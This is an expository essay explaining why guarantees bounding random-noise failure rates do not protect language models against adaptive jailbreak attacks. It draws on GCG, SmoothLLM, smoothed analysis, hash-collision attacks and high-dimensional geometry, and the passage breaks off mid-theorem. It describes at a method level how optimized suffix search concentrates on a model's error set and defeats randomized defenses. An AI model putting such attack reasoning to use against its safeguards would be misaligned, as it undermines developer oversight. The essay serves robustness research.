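# Why robustness guarantees against random perturbation fail against adversarial prompts

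## Random noise, chosen prompts and what a guarantee says

A robustness guarantee for a language model is a claim, backed by proof or measurement, that the model will keep behaving acceptably when its input varies. The variation can be random, such as typing errors in a question, or chosen by someone who wants the model to fail. Much of the mathematics behind such guarantees bounds the chance that random noise, or a typical user's prompt, triggers a harmful answer. An attacker chooses prompts deliberately, using each response to decide what to try next, and needs to succeed only once. A bound on random failures can therefore be correct and very small without hindering the attacker.

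### Prompts, refusals and attacks

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it handles as tokens. These are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands or more. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The input text is called the prompt, and in a chat product the user writes only part of it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the user's question sits between a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the formatting that marks where the model's answer begins.

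Language models learn from internet text, some of it objectionable, so developers train them further (fine-tuning) to decline harmful requests. This training raises the probability of a refusal. It makes a model likely to refuse a plainly worded request for help with a weapon, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse every other wording of the same request.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formalizes this. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, rewrites it and submits the new version. A yes/no judge then compares the model's response with the original request, because the rewriting may have made the intent unrecognizable.

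A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through one channel, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injections, which defeat the intent of the model's user, from jailbreaks, which defeat the intent of its designer.

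Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, they have its parameters and can compute how changing the input would change the output. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the responses. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's probabilities or only its finished text. Keeping the parameters secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop a prompt on an openly available model and then use it against a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023.

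### An optimized attack, by its objective and its cost

An optimized attack is one that a program or a person finds by repeatedly changing a prompt and keeping the changes that bring the harmful result closer. "Closer" needs a number, and harm does not come with one. For their greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG), Zou and colleagues chose a stand-in: the probability that the model's answer opens with a particular phrase of agreement. If x is the whole prompt and y the agreeing phrase, the attack tries to minimize

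L(x) = −log p(y | x)

while changing only a suffix that follows the harmful request. Their reasoning was that a model whose answer has begun in agreement will probably continue with the content itself.

A standard GCG run took 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a 20-token suffix. GCG is now outdated. Nasr and colleagues call such automated attacks slow and expensive, and note that expert humans routinely outdo them. According to Xu and colleagues, most published attacks work on whole prompts and need only black-box access. GCG is still a convenient yardstick because its objective fits on one line and the number of queries can be calculated with a single multiplication.

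### The error set and three quantities

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers, but its central concept, the error set E, also applies to text. E is the set of all inputs on which the system gives the wrong or unsafe result. For jailbreaks, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines a function JB that equals 1 when a response is objectionable and 0 otherwise. E is then the set of prompts P for which JB(LLM(P)) = 1, and jailbreaking means finding any member of E.

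Three easily confused quantities describe E. The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that a randomly perturbed copy of an input x falls in E. It depends on x and on the kind of noise. The distance d(x, E) is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of E. For text, one can count the tokens that differ. The third is whether E contains any input that a given attacker can reach, meaning one the attacker can submit and can find with the time and access available.

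Neither μ nor d(x, E) determines the other without some knowledge of the shape of E and the type of noise. Suppose x is a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the noise replaces one randomly chosen token with a random token. If E contains a single string, which differs from x in one place, the distance is 1, the smallest possible, but μ is only 1/20 × 1/50,000, or one in a million. If E instead contains every string that differs from x in all 20 places, and the noise redraws all 20 tokens, the distance is 20, the largest possible, but μ is more than 99.9 percent.

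The inputs an attacker can use depend on the attacker's situation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) ranks attackers by how restricted those inputs are. The most restricted attacker is given an ordinary image and may change it only in ways that no human could notice. A less restricted attacker illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic filter. This attacker may crop or refilm the picture as crudely as necessary, as long as the audience can still enjoy the fight. The least restricted attacker may submit any input.

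Jailbreaks belong near that far end, so distance matters less for them. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why small distances made sense for images: the right answer depends on the input, so a classifier that answers "dog" after a cat is replaced with a dog has made no mistake. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker doesn't have to stay near any particular x. Even if every member of E lies far from ordinary questions, a jailbreaker can write a prompt that far away. Someone who plants an injection has less freedom because they can't change the user's instruction, but they can word the planted passage however they like.

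E is also hard to define precisely for language models. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, so in practice JB is often another language model, with its own errors and weaknesses. Some automatic judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless. Outputs are also random, so the same prompt may get nine refusals and then a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's probability of a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and reweighting the samples to match the original. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand. To define E despite this randomness, one can choose a threshold τ and include a prompt when its probability of a harmful answer is at least τ. A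 prompt that produces a harmful answer once in ten thousand times is in E at τ = 0.0001 but not at τ = 0.5, even though an attacker can send it repeatedly.

### Counting suffixes: an illustrative example

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible suffixes of length 20. Suppose that 10^80 of them jailbreak the model when attached to a certain harmful request. Nobody has counted how many do, so I made up the 10^80 to illustrate the proportions.

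A random suffix then succeeds with probability 10^80 / 10^94 = 10^−14. If a tester draws 256,000 random suffixes, as many as the queries in a GCG run, the chance that at least one works is about 256,000 × 10^−14, or roughly 3 in a billion. The tester will almost certainly see no failures and can truthfully report that random suffixes almost never jailbreak this model, even though E contains 10^80 suffixes that do. A bound on the random failure rate could rule out every bad suffix only if it were below 10^−94, and no feasible amount of sampling could establish that.

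The difficulty begins at far less extreme odds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

A failed random draw doesn't help the tester choose the next one, but a search with GCG's objective scores every query, so the attacker can tell a poor suffix from a slightly better one long before any suffix works. Choosing the best of 512 candidates narrows the field by a factor of at most 512, so six rounds could narrow it by up to about 10^16, more than the factor of 10^14 the attacker needs. Real scores are much less informative than this best case assumes, but the standard run has 500 rounds. With that budget, Zou and colleagues tuned 20-token prompts to make Vicuna-7B, a small open model of the time, output exact harmful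 strings, and succeeded on 88 of 100 targets. The share of attempted goals on which an attack succeeds is called the attack success rate, and it means little without the test set and budget.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran a real experiment similar in form to the suffix example. They took three small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and fed them random inputs of several kinds, including strings of code and of English words. They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind to find output tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then tested how well those probabilities could be estimated with only 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Plain random sampling was nearly useless because it almost never found even one case in that many calls. Two methods that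 steered the sampling toward inputs likely to trigger the output, one of them adapted from GCG, gave the best estimates.

The same gap appears outside language. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) covers trained agents in simulated driving and humanoid locomotion, where finding one failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent. A search guided by a learned predictor of failure needed 198 times fewer samples in one domain and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

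Guided search can still fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic way to scramble data. Anyone can work out the probability of a given output by treating the hash as random, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible, because a near miss gives no information about where to look next. If jailbreaks were scattered through prompt space like this, a failure rate of 10^−14 would be real protection. Rando and colleagues observe that automated search over prompts is very inefficient, at times close to random search. But they also report that human experts find attacks that the automated methods miss, so the weakness of one search program is poor evidence that E is out of reach.

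### The parts of a guarantee

An average-case guarantee bounds how often a system fails when inputs come from a stated probability distribution D. If E is the set of inputs on which the system fails, the probability that an x drawn from D falls in E is at most some ε. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set S, including the one an attacker would choose, so S and E have no member in common. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, while no such procedure exists for the worst case. The tester in the suffix example had good evidence for an average-case guarantee but none for a worst-case one.

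Some methods combine random noise with adversarial inputs. Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's expected performance when an adversary picks the input and random noise then perturbs it. Randomized smoothing replaces a model's decision with its average or majority decision over randomly perturbed copies of the input. How well any such result holds against an attacker depends on who chooses the input, who adds the noise, which input changes the guarantee covers and what it assumes about the attack.

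An attacker's choice of input depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender who moves second has a large advantage, because any attack procedure fixed in advance produces some distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. The defender no longer has a fixed distribution to train on once the attacker can respond to the finished model. Attackers can do this with a deployed chatbot, whereas a published test set of old jailbreaks is fixed before the defender moves.

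Noise protects against an attacker only if it is added after the attacker chooses a prompt and is outside the attacker's control. Ordinary users' typing errors don't affect an attacker who submits an exact string, but a defender can impose noise on that attacker by randomly altering each incoming prompt. Carlini and colleagues follow the rule from cryptography that the attacker knows how the defense works, but they allow the defender to keep the random draws secret, provided each query gets a fresh one. If the defense instead added the same random vector to every output, an attacker could find that vector by comparing the expected output with the observed one, and then subtract it.

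A guarantee for all prompts within, say, three replaced tokens of a given prompt does not cover a fourth replacement, an inserted sentence or a complete paraphrase. An attack outside these limits does not refute the guarantee, and Carlini and colleagues insist that attackers' papers respect this. Such an attack may still show that the guarantee has limited use.

The easiest part of a guarantee to overlook is what it assumes about the attack. Robey and colleagues derive an exact formula for the probability that their defense, which perturbs copies of a prompt and takes a vote, stops an adversarial suffix. The formula applies to suffixes that are k-unstable, meaning that they stop working whenever at least k of their characters change. Robey and colleagues tested existing suffixes and found that they were fragile in this way. In an adaptive attack, however, the attacker designs the prompt with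 knowledge of the defense and can aim for one that is not fragile. The formula would not apply to such a prompt. Carlini and colleagues, writing mainly about image classifiers in 2019, said that testing a defense only against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

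## Smoothed analysis and the order in which attacker and noise act

In smoothed analysis, a small amount of random noise does protect against an adversary. The theory explains why some algorithms run quickly in practice even though contrived inputs make them very slow, and its guarantee covers every input the adversary could pick. Whether that guarantee carries over to jailbreaks depends mainly on whether the noise comes before or after the attacker's choice.

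### Three measures of an algorithm

Let T(x) be the time an algorithm takes on input x. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure that sits between the two older ones. In a later survey, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, they write all three side by side. For inputs of size n:

C_worst(n) = max_x T(x)

C_ave(n) = E_r [T(r)]

C_smooth(n, σ) = max_x E_r [T(x + σ‖x‖r)]

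"Max" means an adversary picks the worst possible input, and E is an average over random draws. In the average-case formula, the random draw r is the entire input. In the smoothed formula, the adversary picks x, and r is only the noise, usually Gaussian (bell-curve). The factor ‖x‖ is the size of x, so σ measures the noise relative to the input.

The order of max and E matters. The adversary knows the algorithm and the noise level, but must choose x before seeing r. If the adversary could see r first, the measure would be E_r [max_x T(x + σ‖x‖r)]. The adversary could then choose x so that adding the noise produces exactly the slowest input. Such an x exists as long as the noise is smaller than the input, so the result would again be the worst case.

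A smoothed guarantee is much stronger than an average-case one. Spielman and Teng point out that when σ is small, the neighborhood of any one input holds an exponentially small fraction of the probability in an average-case analysis. An algorithm can therefore do very well on average but badly throughout some neighborhood. Likewise, a model can have a low failure rate on typical prompts and still fail on every prompt in a cluster of similar ones.

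### The simplex method and its brittle bad inputs

The classic application is linear programming, which means finding the largest value of a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labor and materials. With d variables, the constraints define a d-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best solution is normally at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to neighboring corner, increasing the quantity at each step. It routinely solves problems with millions of variables (Roughgarden, 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*).

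In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. The feasible region of each program is a slightly squashed cube, which in 50 dimensions has 2^50, or about 10^15, corners. Researchers have since constructed similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner. Average-case results from the 1970s and 1980s showed that the method is fast on random programs, but real programs have structure that random ones lack.

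Spielman and Teng proved that a little random noise breaks the traps. They studied a version of the method whose path can be traced on a two-dimensional shadow of the solid. The shadow is a convex polygon, so a walk all the way around it turns through 360 degrees in total. If every corner turned the path by at least one degree, there could be at most 360 corners, so a very long path needs many corners that are almost flat. Noise in the constraints makes most of those corners noticeably sharper. This is the intuition Spielman and Teng give for their result, though the full proof has to deal with several complications, including how to measure angles in many dimensions.

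Their original bound on the running time, for n constraints, was of order σ^−30 d^55 n^86. That is polynomial, and so far better than exponential, but enormous. After two decades of improvements by several groups, Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, found a simplex method that needs only about

σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4)

steps. Halving the noise multiplies the original bound by 2^30, roughly a billion, and the new one by 1.4.

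Both bounds grow without limit as σ approaches zero. Bach and Huiberts also showed that some growth is unavoidable by constructing programs, with very many constraints, on which every simplex method needs a number of steps that grows like σ^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Spielman and Teng had already observed that exponentially small noise doesn't disturb the known traps. At σ = 0 there is no noise to average over, so the protection disappears and C_smooth equals C_worst.

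### The same argument for prompts

To apply this to safety, replace the running time T(x) with a function that equals 1 if x is in the error set E and 0 otherwise. The average of this function over noise is the noise error rate μ(x), so the smoothed measure becomes

max_x μ(x),

the highest noise error rate around any prompt. The worst-case measure is simply 1 if E contains any prompt at all, and 0 if it doesn't.

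An optimist could argue that optimized jailbreak suffixes resemble the simplex traps, because they are contrived and changing a few characters often breaks them. Since real text is full of typing errors and variations in wording, the optimist would conclude that jailbreaks, like the Klee–Minty cube, matter only in worst-case analysis if the model behaves well on almost every prompt near any given prompt.

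The argument can go wrong even when its mathematics is right. Suppose again that E contains a single 20-token suffix, from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that the noise replaces one randomly chosen token with a random one. If the attacker sends the bad suffix, the noise leaves it intact only if the random token matches the one it replaces, which has a probability of 1 in 50,000. Any other suffix is even less likely to end up in E. The smoothed failure rate is therefore 0.002 percent, even against an adversary who knows exactly where E is. But if nobody applies the noise, an attacker who sends the bad suffix succeeds every time.

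### Noise before the attack and noise after it

Bläser and Manthey (2012), in *Smoothed Complexity Theory*, contrast smoothed analysis with an older family of semi-random models, in which an adversary modifies a randomly generated instance. In smoothed analysis, the adversary chooses the instance before random noise perturbs it. They caution that, because of this difference, results from the older models don't fit easily into smoothed complexity theory.

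A chat interface passes the attacker's text to the model unchanged, so the noise level on the prompt is zero. Training involves randomness in the model's initial parameters and the order of its data, but the attacker starts work only once the model is finished. The attacker therefore acts after the randomness, as in semi-random models.

Some randomness comes later, when the software picks each token of the answer, but it doesn't change the prompt, so the prompt stays in E.

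For linear programs, it is plausible to assume that noise acts after the input is chosen, because the data often come from measurements and nobody is trying to slow the solver down. Roughgarden describes worst-case analysis as assuming a "Murphy's Law" model of data, in which the input is as bad as possible for the chosen algorithm, and calls this paranoid "outside of security applications". Jailbreaking is a security application, so the pessimistic assumption that smoothed analysis was designed to avoid is accurate here, because the user is trying to find inputs that make the model fail.

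### Noise that leaves the problem intact

Even if the noise arrived after the attacker's choice, it would have to be small enough that the perturbed input poses essentially the same problem as the original. This is easy to arrange with numbers. If a coefficient is 0.7312845 and the noise affects the fourth decimal place onward, the first three digits survive and the rest become random. The noise is small, yet it randomizes most of the digits in the input. Bläser and Manthey note that the standard results rely on perturbing all but the first few digits.

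Text has no low-order digits that noise can change with little effect on the meaning. Randomizing all but the first few words of a prompt destroys the question, and changing a single character can turn "now" into "not", or a dose of 10 milligrams into 90. Bläser and Manthey say that Gaussian noise cannot be used for discrete problems in general, so they cap the probability of each possible input instead.

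Researchers have devised several kinds of noise for discrete inputs. *Polynomial-time trace reconstruction in the smoothed complexity model* (2020) starts from a worst-case binary string and replaces each bit, with a fixed probability, by a random bit. *Smoothed Analysis of Trie Height by Star-like PFAs* (2020) studies tries, which are data structures that store strings. It allows random insertions, deletions and substitutions, and requires the noise to resemble what real inputs undergo. Sometimes the noise has to follow the structure of the problem. *Theoretical analysis of edit distance algorithms* (2022) describes a model for comparing two related strings, such as DNA sequences, in which the noise must change their longest common subsequence in the same way in both. Otherwise the noise would erase the relationship the algorithm is meant to detect.

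None of these models determines the right noise for a prompt. If each token has a 5 percent chance of replacement, a 20-token suffix has a 0.95^20, or 36 percent, chance of remaining unchanged, and so does a harmless 20-token question. Such noise is useful only if attacks are more sensitive to damage than harmless questions. That may be true of a string of odd characters, but a jailbreak that works through its meaning can be as tolerant of typing errors as any other fluent text.

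Even for the simplex method, the result depends on the kind of noise, because an input can stay hard under one kind and become easy under another. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that fewer than 0.1 percent of the entries in most practical linear programs are nonzero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them nonzero. Spielman and Teng had suggested noise that leaves the zeros unchanged. Bach and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the exponential case, since a standard version of the simplex method still follows an exponentially long path on a Klee–Minty cube after all its nonzero entries are perturbed by a small constant amount.

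Tiny noise can ruin the solution to a real problem. In one constraint of a standard test program, independent random changes of only 0.1 percent to the less tidy coefficients make the original solution violate the constraint by 150 percent on average. The coefficients look arbitrary but may be related in ways that independent noise destroys, and words in a sentence depend on one another at least as much.

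### Almost every input in a neighborhood

Spielman and Teng describe an algorithm with a good smoothed analysis as one that performs well on "almost all inputs in every small neighborhood of inputs". "Almost all" can still exclude a large number of prompts. About a million suffixes differ from a given 20-token suffix in at most one place. If one in a million of them is bad, the model behaves well on 99.9999 percent of the neighborhood, but there is still a bad suffix for an attacker to find. If two places can change, the neighborhood grows to about 5 × 10^11 suffixes, and the same share amounts to nearly half a million bad ones.

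For running time, a guarantee that holds for "almost all" cases is usually enough, because a slow run is only a nuisance and a program can detect it with a timer. Bläser and Manthey show that a problem has an algorithm that is efficient in the smoothed sense exactly when it has one that either answers correctly or reports failure, with a probability of failure that the user can make as small as desired by allowing more time. A language model that gives a harmful answer doesn't report a failure. The system would need a reliable way to recognize harm, and the available automatic judges make mistakes.

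Algorithms that are fast on random inputs can also be slow when an attacker chooses the inputs. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) attacked hash tables, which store items in numbered buckets and compute each item's bucket from its content. Lookups are fast when the items spread out. With b buckets and n random items, the probability that all land in one bucket is (1/b)^(n−1). For 1,000 buckets and 11 items, that is 10^−30.

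Crosby and Wallach exploited the fixed, public formula that the programming language Perl used to assign items to buckets. In half an hour on an ordinary computer of the time, they found 46 eight-letter strings to which the formula gave the value zero. The formula also gave zero for any three of these strings joined together, so they had 46^3, or about 97,000, colliding inputs. Loading such inputs took Perl almost two hours. Inputs designed to collide in a different version of Perl took two seconds. The average-case analysis of hash tables was correct, but it described inputs that the attackers had no reason to send.

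One program Crosby and Wallach examined, a server that looks up internet addresses, had the kind of defense that Bläser and Manthey's result suggests. After following a chain of 100 items in one bucket, it stopped searching and treated the item as missing. This works because a long chain is easy to detect.

### Adversaries with limited precision

A more recent form of smoothed analysis drops the separate noise and limits the adversary directly. The adversary chooses a probability distribution, and chance draws the input from it. In the definition that Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, use, a distribution P is κ-smooth if every set A of inputs satisfies

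P(A) ≤ U(A) / κ,

where U(A) is the share of all inputs that lie in A. (They write σ for κ.) At κ = 1 the adversary has to draw uniformly from all inputs. Smaller values allow more concentration, and if there are N possible inputs, κ = 1/N allows the adversary to pick a single one.

A guessing game shows why this limit helps. A learner has to say whether numbers between 0 and 1 lie above or below a hidden threshold. Each answer narrows the interval that could contain the threshold. An unrestricted adversary can always choose the next number inside that interval, however narrow, and keep forcing mistakes indefinitely. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) explain in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* that a κ-smooth adversary has limited precision. If κ = 1/100 and the interval is one millionth wide, the probability that the next number falls inside it is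 at most 1 in 10,000.

The game is an instance of online learning, in which a learner predicts, sees the right answer and adjusts, round after round. The usual measure of failure is regret: the learner's mistakes minus those of the best single rule in some class, chosen with hindsight. The 2021 paper covers adaptive adversaries, who pick each new distribution after seeing all earlier inputs and predictions. Over T rounds, and for a class of rules with complexity d (its VC dimension), regret is at most of order

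√(T d ln(T/(dκ))) + d ln(T/(dκ)),

apart from further logarithmic factors. Regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero, even though the adversary adapts.

The proof compares the adversary with uniform sampling. One can sample from the adversary's κ-smooth distribution by drawing inputs uniformly and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight in that distribution. On average, a fraction κ of the draws is accepted. With κ = 1/100, the chance that none of 2,000 draws is accepted is 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion. The adversary's inputs therefore almost certainly lie in a pool of uniform samples, 2,000 for each round, however the adversary adapts. If the pool would probably miss some small set, the adversary's inputs will probably miss it too.

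This result does not establish protection against adaptive jailbreakers, because it assumes that the learner gets the right answer after every round and is allowed mistakes. For T = 10,000 and d = 1, the formula without its hidden constants gives a regret of about 390 when κ = 1/100 and about 1,730 when κ = 10^−94. The learner copes with even an extremely precise adversary because the formula depends on κ only through a logarithm. But 1,730 excess mistakes in 10,000 rounds, which may be respectable for a learning algorithm, could be 1,730 harmful answers from a safety system.

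The probability of hitting a particular set has no such logarithm. In the suffix-counting example, 10^80 of the 10^94 possible suffixes jailbreak the model, so U(E) = 10^−14. The bound then depends on how widely the attacker has to spread the choice:

| κ | Suffixes the choice must cover, at least | Bound on success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^94 | 10^−14 |
| 1/100 | 10^92 | 10^−12 |
| 10^−14 | 10^80 | 1 |
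| 10^−94 | 1 | 10^80, so no limit |

The guarantee is strong at κ = 1/100. It fails at κ = 10^−14, where the attacker can choose uniformly among the 10^80 bad suffixes and succeed every time. For an attacker who sends one chosen suffix, κ is about 10^−94 and the upper bound on the probability of success is about 10^80, which rules out nothing.

Search produces this concentration. Picking the best of 512 independent random suffixes gives a κ of 1/512, and the ideal six-round search described earlier would bring κ below 10^−16. Assuming that an attacker is κ-smooth for some moderate κ therefore means assuming that the search fails.

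The comparison distribution doesn't have to be uniform, and for prompts it probably shouldn't be, since most random token strings are gibberish. One could compare the attacker with ordinary users instead. If one user prompt in 100 million triggers a harmful answer, and the attacker is at most 1,000 times as likely as users to send a prompt from any given set, then each attempt succeeds with probability at most 1 in 100,000. That 1,000-fold limit might hold for a curious user who rephrases forbidden questions, but it doesn't hold for someone who pastes in a string that ordinary users would never type.

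Nobody knows the distribution of ordinary prompts exactly, and it changes over time. Most of the theory assumes that the learner knows the comparison distribution. Liu and Roy (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*. They prove regret bounds without it for one kind of prediction problem, and a lower bound showing that not knowing the distribution can make learning harder. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) also studies a learner that never knows the comparison distribution. Both papers still require the adversary's inputs to be smooth relative to some distribution, which a chat interface doesn't enforce.

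### Noise from the defender

The defender can ensure that the attacker acts before the noise by being the one who adds the noise. Crosby and Wallach recommended this approach for hash tables. They suggested choosing the hash function at random from a suitable family, so that attackers cannot predict which inputs will collide. Attackers can still send any input, but they have to choose it without knowing which function was drawn.

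A defender can alter a prompt after it arrives, as Robey and colleagues do in SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) credits with the first formal guarantee against jailbreaks. The noise then acts after the attacker, as smoothed analysis requires. In the example with a single bad suffix, if the attacker submits that suffix and the defender replaces one token at random, the probability that the model receives it intact drops from 1 to 1 in 50,000. When the defender draws fresh noise for every query, max_x μ(x) bounds any attacker's chance of success against one altered copy. Randomized smoothing builds on this bound to certify decisions for whole sets of inputs.

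Adding the noise after the attacker has chosen a prompt doesn't make max_x μ(x) small, and the defender still has to choose noise that leaves honest prompts usable. An attacker who knows about the noise will look for a prompt with a high μ(x) instead of just any prompt in E. If such a prompt exists, most of its altered copies will still jailbreak the model.

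## How errors can be rare under noise and still close by

When an input has many dimensions, errors can be so rare under noise that no test finds one, while the nearest error is still much closer to the input than a typical noisy copy is. Researchers worked out this geometry for image classifiers, mostly between 2015 and 2023. The experiments are now of historical interest, but the mathematics is simple enough that we can check which parts apply to prompts.

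### Aimed changes and random ones

An image classifier receives each image as a list of d numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold, so a flat boundary separates its two answers. The size of a change to an image is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the d numbers.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a toy task with two classes of image, one showing a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels, without detecting the line.

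Suppose someone changes each of an image's d pixels by a small amount s. The Euclidean size of the change is s√d, whichever pixels get brighter or darker. If the change is aimed at raising the total brightness, every pixel gets brighter and the total rises by s × d. If each pixel gets brighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about s√d. The aimed change therefore moves the total about √d times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

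The same reasoning works for any flat boundary. Let r be the distance from the input to the boundary, measured perpendicular to the boundary. A random step of length 1 has d components whose squares add up to 1, so its component in the perpendicular direction is typically about 1/√d. A random step of length t therefore moves the input only about t/√d toward or away from the boundary, and reaching the boundary takes a random step of length about r√d. For the small color images in CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.

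Fawzi and colleagues also proved exact limits. They define robustness to random noise as the largest noise size at which at most a share ε of random perturbations changes the decision. Averaged over the data, and for ε below 1/12, the ratio of this size to the smallest aimed perturbation lies between

√d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε).

At ε = 1 percent, the ratio of random to aimed perturbation size is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d, or about 9 to 30 for images of 784 pixels. In a test of a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 5s in images of that size, the average sizes were 0.97 for random perturbations and 0.08 for aimed ones, a ratio of 12. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

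Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to semi-random noise, in which an adversary finds the smallest successful perturbation using only m randomly chosen directions. That perturbation is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one overall. The noise is fully random when m = 1, and the adversary has full control when m = d. Even limited control helps the adversary a lot, because with only 1 percent of the directions the required perturbation is only about 10 times the minimum.

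Their proof covers curved boundaries only if they are nearly flat. The radius of curvature must be at least about 5d/m times the distance r, or more than 15,000 times r for purely random noise on a CIFAR-10 image. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. On four image networks, with m between 1 and 100 percent of d, the average ratio stayed within 10 percent of √(d/m). Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked almost flat, except where the boundaries of different classes met.

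### From a noise error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues used the flat boundary to convert a noise error rate into a distance. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is a single Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, however large d is. An error occurs when this draw exceeds the distance r.

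Let Φ(t) be the probability that a Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Then μ = Φ(−r/σ), and solving for the distance gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Since Φ(−2.33) is 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. (Φ⁻¹ also appears in the formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing.)

With σ = 0.1 and a noise error rate of 1 percent, the nearest error is about 0.23 away (0.1 × 2.33), regardless of the dimension. A typical noisy copy is σ√d from the original, so its distance grows with the dimension d. That distance is 0.17 in three dimensions, which is closer than the nearest error, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error.

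Lower error rates increase the distance surprisingly little:

| Noise error rate μ | Distance to nearest error, in units of σ | Distance when σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 0.60 |
| 10^−14 | 7.65 | 0.77 |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls by a factor of a trillion, but the distance to the nearest error grows only 3.3-fold. Even at an error rate of 10^−14, the nearest error is about one-seventh as far away as a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image.

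Neural networks don't have exactly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, then used a gradient-guided search to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviation was in a network trained on adversarial examples, where the search found errors farther away than predicted.

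The formula is less reliable for individual images. With σ = 0.08, one network misclassified 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search for "poodle" errors found one at 0.189. But a search for any error found one at 0.024, which the network classified as "indri", a kind of lemur. The noise test had detected one region of errors, but another region was about eight times closer.

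### A theorem for any error set

The half-space formula depends on the shape of the boundary, but a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for any shape. In the classic isoperimetric problem, the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter is a circle. In the Gaussian version, the set of a given probability that gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance in every direction is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

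Let x′ be a noisy copy of x, and let E be any error set that x′ hits with probability μ. Then for every distance t,

P[x′ lies within t of E] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

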